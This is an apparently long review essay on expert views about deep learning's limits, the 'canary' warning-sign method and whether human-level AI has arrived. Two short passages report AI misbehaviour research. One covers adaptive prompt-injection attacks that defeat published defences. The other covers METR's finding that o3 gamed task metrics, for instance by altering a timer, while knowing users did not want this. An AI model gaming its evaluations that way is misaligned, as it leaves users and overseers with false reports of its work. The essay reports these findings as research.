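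Neither case is long-term planning. Some evidence on that comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and then gave the tasks to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about 50 minutes. The task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and later models have gone far beyond an hour. Coding agents now turn written descriptions into working programs, which was Chollet's example of something no amount of training data would achieve. But he was writing about plain deep networks, and these agents run their code, read the error messages and try again. Finishing a long task is also weaker evidence of internal planning than the Sokoban study, because an agent can make a lot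 of progress by correcting its mistakes.

### Intervention

Reinforcement learning has changed how language models learn to reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed this clearly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a language model that had learnt to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers. They rewarded correct final answers in the right format and gave the model no human examples of how to reason. Its accuracy on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps.

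Where a computer can check the result, a model can generate its own experience by trying things, which answers part of the worry about data. The gains came first in mathematics and programming, where success is unusually easy to define. This fits P10's complaint that deep learning works best on well-defined tasks.

A maths problem is hardly the "complex, real environment" in Cremer's question, and robots still face the difficulties that pessimists described. *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, published by the company Physical Intelligence in November 2025, describes robots controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robots first learnt from demonstrations and then practised tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes, while people corrected some of their mistakes. Practice more than doubled the rate at which they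 completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. So deep learning can support learning by intervention in the physical world, although these robots were refining skills that people had already demonstrated rather than discovering how an environment such as a kitchen works.

Whether HLMI requires such learning is still open, and the success of models trained mostly on text has weakened the case that it does. But Cremer's definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tests, and passing them is a narrower goal than coping with an unfamiliar workplace.

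### Limitations outside the five questions

Grammar is the easiest item on the list to cross off. Models' grasp of it was still disputed in 2023. ICREA's *Artificial Intelligence applications do not understand the limits of grammar like humans* describes an experiment from that year in which three leading language models did worse than people at judging whether sentences were well formed. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that asking a model for its opinion is a poor measure of what it has learnt. When they compared the probabilities that models assigned to good and bad sentences, the results agreed well with human judgements. Cremer's interviewee had named constructing and decomposing sentences as the limitation, and current models do both fluently. They can also follow the plot and characters of a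 long story, so reading comprehension, as the list described it, can be crossed off too.

Scaling has not solved the problem of learning from little data. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimated that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The model needed roughly a hundred thousand times as much text. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* proposed adding this gap to Cremer's five questions as a sixth. Trained models learn much faster within a single prompt, and the ConceptARC puzzles give only three examples of each rule, but this speed depends on the earlier training. The better of two models that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on puzzles got only 17.6% of the grids right.

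Adversarial attacks also remain a problem, although the typical target has changed from image classifiers to chatbots and agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against inputs that make a language model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

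Better models have made the difficulty of metric identification easier to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. For example, it altered the timer when asked to make a program faster. When METR asked whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time. It could distinguish the measure from the goal but pursued the measure anyway, probably because training had rewarded high scores. Researchers still do not know how to choose a metric that is safe to optimise.

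The question of conscious perception is as unsettled as it was in 2020, because researchers have no agreed test for it. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew up 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, so anyone who rejects the theories can also reject the indicators. They judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

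### What counts as scaling

Most of these successes came from systems that not only use more data and computing power than the ones Cremer's interviewees knew, but also add reinforcement learning, tools such as code interpreters, and long written reasoning before the answer. Who was right about deep learning therefore depends on whether one counts these additions as part of it.

Cremer's definition of deep learning as end-to-end training by differentiable computation helps only a little in deciding what counts. Reinforcement learning fits fairly easily, because it adjusts the same weights by the same kind of gradient steps. A code interpreter does not fit, because no gradient passes through it. Written reasoning is somewhere in between, because the network produces it but choosing each word is not a differentiable step. A network with tools could therefore qualify as HLMI while people still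 disagreed about whether deep learning had achieved it.

Optimists can point out that the ingredients of the new methods are old. Researchers had combined deep networks with reinforcement learning years before the interviews, and P8 had allowed for "some ingenuity and good ideas" along with much more computing power. Step-by-step reasoning had also begun to appear in language models as they grew, before anyone rewarded it. The new methods also benefit from scaling. In the tests by Beger and colleagues, o3's accuracy on number grids rose from 68.3% to 77.1% with more reasoning effort, which means extra computing power used while the model is answering instead of during training.

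Pessimists can reply that making networks bigger was not enough. DeepSeek's starting model was already very large, and it solved fewer than a sixth of the competition problems until the researchers changed how it learnt. Among the models that Mondorf and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B got 10.5% of the grids right, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5%. The number of parameters cannot explain that difference, though more or better training might. *Ten Hard Problems* had predicted that further gains would come more from better algorithms and data than from adding parameters.

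It is also hard to divide the credit between model size and training method, because each did more in combination with the other. When DeepSeek's researchers applied similar reinforcement learning to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 47.0% on the competition problems, compared with 71.0% for the large one.

The evidence counts against the more extreme views. P10's hunch that deep learning "isn't going anywhere" looks wrong, and so does any hope that larger networks would be enough without changes in training. Most interviewees held neither view so firmly. To score their predictions, someone would have had to ask both optimists and pessimists in 2019 how new a method must be to count as a missing insight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls the choice between scaling and new approaches "arguably the central disagreement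 in AGI forecasting". It suggests watching whether the next, larger models become robust at unfamiliar reasoning, causal inference and long multi-step problems. If developers change the training methods at the same time as the size, a good result could still be read either as a success for scaling or as evidence that new methods were needed.

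## Turning the limitations into warning signs

Before the study was published, Cremer also used the interviews to look for warning signs with Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wanted to find limitations that, once overcome, would probably be followed soon by many others. They called overcoming such a limitation a canary, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They presented the idea at a workshop in 2020 and developed it in a journal article in February 2021, which was republished as a book chapter in 2024.

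### From a list to a map

The method starts from an event that people want warning of, such as the arrival of HLMI. Experts name the obstacles to it, and the researchers restate each obstacle as a milestone. For example, if experts say that deep learning needs too many examples, the milestone is the ability to learn from small amounts of data. The 25 interviews had already supplied the obstacles.

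Experts then draw a graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted people from several disciplines to do this together, because machine learning researchers know what current systems lack and psychologists know the order in which abilities develop in children and animals. The group would argue over the arrows and vote if it could not agree.

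Cremer and Whittlestone used a fuzzy cognitive map in their 2020 paper. In such a map, each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 for how far it is present, and each arrow between milestones can have a weight for how strongly one influences the other. With weights, a computer could simulate how progress on one milestone spreads to the rest. They left out the weights, so their map shows only which milestones help which.

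The last step is to pick the canaries. A milestone can qualify by having many outgoing arrows or, as the 2021 article added, by being a bottleneck. For example, if the only route to causal reasoning ran through one other milestone, that milestone would be a canary even if it had no other outgoing arrows.

All this assumes that abilities tend to arrive in sequence. Cremer and Whittlestone mention the theory that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans. They also argue that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, enabled rapid progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Gradient descent is the closer parallel to HLMI, but they chose it with hindsight. Someone drawing a map in 1990 would have had to pick it out from many ideas that led nowhere.

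Cremer and Whittlestone identified three candidate canaries for HLMI. The first, which combines representation, variable binding and disentanglement, is the ability to form abstract, discrete representations whose parts a system can separate and reuse. They expected this to help with grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory is also the second candidate. The third, positing unobservables such as number or another person's intentions, was added only in 2021. It seems to be a bottleneck because the map places it between forming abstract concepts and reasoning about causes.

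Cremer and Whittlestone also sketched how the method would work for election manipulation. Researchers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. If they said that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, experts would map the language skills that a more convincing bot needs. One of these, such as detecting the feeling behind a message, might be the canary. Regulators could monitor research on it, and panels of citizens could debate the risk in advance. The method seems better suited to this problem than to HLMI, because campaigners know from daily work what limits them, while nobody in 2020 had experience of building HLMI.

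### Flexible memory, arrow by arrow

Cremer and Whittlestone explain the arrows around flexible memory in the most detail. The only arrow leading into it comes from the milestone for compact, abstract representations. An AI office assistant that kept every second of video from every meeting would soon run out of space and struggle to find anything. It has to reduce a meeting to something like "the launch is now in May" for its memory to be very useful.

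Five arrows lead from flexible memory. One goes to reinterpretation, because an assistant that learns May was a mistake has to find what it stored and change it. Two others go to continual learning and to learning from changing data. The assistant must add new dates as they arrive without losing what is still correct. Cremer and Whittlestone give the same explanation for both of these arrows, which strengthens the suspicion that the two abilities are one limitation under different names.

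Another arrow leads to brittle environments, where feedback is slow. A shopkeeper who orders too many coats in spring and has to sell them off in winter can learn from the mistake only if they remember the order. The remaining arrow leads to analogical reasoning, because comparing a new situation with an old one requires retrieving the old one in a form abstract enough to compare.

The 2020 text also says flexible memory should help machines learn how to learn, although its close-up of the graph shows no arrow for this. The 2021 text mentions reinterpretation instead. Such small changes matter if the number of arrows determines which milestones are canaries.

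### Memory in language models by 2026

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what it picks up in a conversation only while the text remains in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, which reviewed the literature up to January 2023, found that most systems had neither memory across sessions nor continual learning. Developers have since given models notepads, files they can reopen and databases of memories they can search.

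*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much such systems learn from experience. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so remembering the database's quirks helps its score. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

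To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem. They then expressed the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience therefore has a gain of 25%. The best result was about the same: Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% on average when it kept its whole history in the context window. It gained 18.2% when it had to maintain a notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history gained 20.1% and cost about $18 a run, while a system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% and cost about $63.

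Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems is a little too broad, because a system that searches stored memories gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, practically the same as plain context. Plain context requires the model to reread everything, which is a crude substitute for the flexible memory that interviewees described and stops working when the history outgrows the context window. Models also often stuck to early mistakes after feedback had exposed them, which is a failure of reinterpretation.

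The benchmark's sequences are much shorter than a real job, and Asawa and colleagues did not test systems that update their weights. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only 12 systems and none of the newest models. The organisers were working on human scores for comparison, so it is unclear how an average adult would do.

Newer models may use memory better. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game in which early choices can pay off much later. Access to saved files improved its play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

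Learning by changing the weights has its own problems. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that catastrophic forgetting of old skills also affects language models and gets worse as they grow, so scaling may worsen this limitation. There is also an institutional obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests that all refer to one particular set of weights, so the model loses its certification if the weights change. The paper proposes a way to keep learning without changing the released file, but one of the eight steps in its argument is still open. A company might therefore keep a model's weights fixed even if forgetting were no longer a problem, and a map of technical milestones would not show that.

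### Whether the other abilities waited

If flexible memory were a prerequisite for other abilities, those abilities should have stayed out of reach. Continual learning and reinterpretation over long sequences did remain weak, but analogical reasoning improved a great deal. For example, models now solve many of the coloured-grid puzzles, which require no memory from one puzzle to the next. Coding agents now finish long tasks too, although software is not a very brittle environment, because errors usually produce a message within seconds.

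On the map, grammar and mathematical reasoning also depend on discrete, reusable representations. Models now write grammatical sentences and prove new theorems, while researchers still disagree about how far the representations inside them work like symbols. Networks may have learnt good enough representations without anyone noticing. That would be a problem for the method, because a canary is useful only if people can see it before they see what it warns of. Alternatively, training on more text may have improved many abilities at once. The map cannot easily show a common cause like this, because its arrows run from one milestone to another.

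None of this refutes the map, because an arrow from A to B means only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, and B could also be achieved in another way. The explanations of individual arrows often make the stronger claim that one ability is a prerequisite for another. For continual learning, that claim seems right but close to true by definition, since a system that cannot store and revise knowledge can hardly keep learning.

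Researchers can learn more by changing a system's memory and seeing what else improves. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested this kind of research, using the link between memory and brittle environments as their example. Anthropic's result in Slay the Spire is consistent with that link. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, accumulated experience helped the top-ranked system a lot with forecasting sales but hardly at all with poker. To make the whole map testable, someone would have to add weights and deadlines, for example by stating how much a given improvement in memory should raise a system's profits from running a small business within two years.

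### How much warning the map can give

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map alone and called it far from definitive. In 2020, they planned a full study with a broader range of experts, but the map in the 2021 article was again their own. They cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between milestones plausible, so another pair of researchers might well have drawn different arrows and chosen different canaries.

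The warning may also come too late. A canary gives people time to prepare only if there is a delay before the next milestones, and Cremer and Whittlestone accept that progress could sometimes follow very quickly. They suggest adding estimates of these delays to the graph. They prefer some false alarms to a missed warning, so they would set a low threshold for what counts as a canary. But if the threshold is too low, identifying canaries no longer helps people decide what to watch.

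They also worried that mapping the milestones could speed up progress towards the systems they wanted time to prepare for. Cremer's interview study treats that possibility as a benefit and presents expert disagreement as a road map for progress in AI. It is hard to give regulators a list of what to watch without also showing laboratories what to work on.

The canaries do not directly conflict with Cremer's caution against looking more than a few years ahead, because they have no dates. But mapping a path from the limitations of 2019 to HLMI means assuming that the same obstacles will still matter when HLMI is close. Some, such as grammar, stopped mattering within a few years. Flexible memory has stayed relevant for longer and is still worth tracking.

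### Whether HLMI has arrived

Cremer defined HLMI by tests that did not exist. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) offer something close to them in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts psychologists' tests for people, using a theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. It weights ten abilities equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Long-term memory storage was a particular weakness, which supports the choice to watch flexible memory.

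GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to HLMI. The score uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark, which is a higher standard than Cremer's average adult. But equal weighting can hide a serious gap. A system that could store nothing new would still score 90% if it got full marks on everything else, though it would be useless in many jobs. The scores also predate the much stronger models of 2026.

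The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most average adults would also fail at professional projects outside their own trade, so a low score does not rule out HLMI. A high score would not establish it either, because freelance projects are largely self-contained and do not test whether a worker can learn a job over several months.

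The public argument about AGI has the same problem with standards. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang had not defined the term, but criticized Marcus for now arguing from ten requirements in a bet when he had helped develop a published definition. It said several of the requirements looked more like superintelligence.

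Cremer's standard is lower than either of Marcus's. Current models very probably beat the average adult on most written tests of reasoning, language and knowledge. The clearest doubt is whether they can learn on the job, which depends partly on whether notes and files count as memory. They probably should count, since her definition allows a set of systems working together. Even so, whether HLMI has arrived could depend on which reasonable set of tests is used.

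### Later uses and newer surveys

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* brought Cremer's five questions into AI2050, a research programme to which Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million over five years. The paper calls the questions "wide-open scientific questions", but its version of the abstraction question leaves out Cremer's word "current". Without that word, the question stays relevant for longer, but a negative result from one generation of networks can no longer settle it.

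The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That gives some idea of how common the pessimists' view was, which Cremer's 25 purposively chosen interviews could not do. But the percentage does not show which obstacles respondents had in mind, or whether they counted reinforcement learning and tools as part of current approaches.

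In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which returned to predicting dates. Participants forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much harder standard than HLMI. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. Including proven forecasters partly answers Cremer's complaint that earlier surveys relied on people without forecasting skill.

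A median date still does not show what evidence would change it. Someone who thinks continual learning is the main obstacle should move their date a lot after a breakthrough in memory, while someone more worried about reliability might barely move theirs. Cremer and Whittlestone had suggested combining the two kinds of study by using interviews to find the milestones, then surveying a much larger group to check which ones are widely accepted. Neither version of their own map was checked with such a survey.
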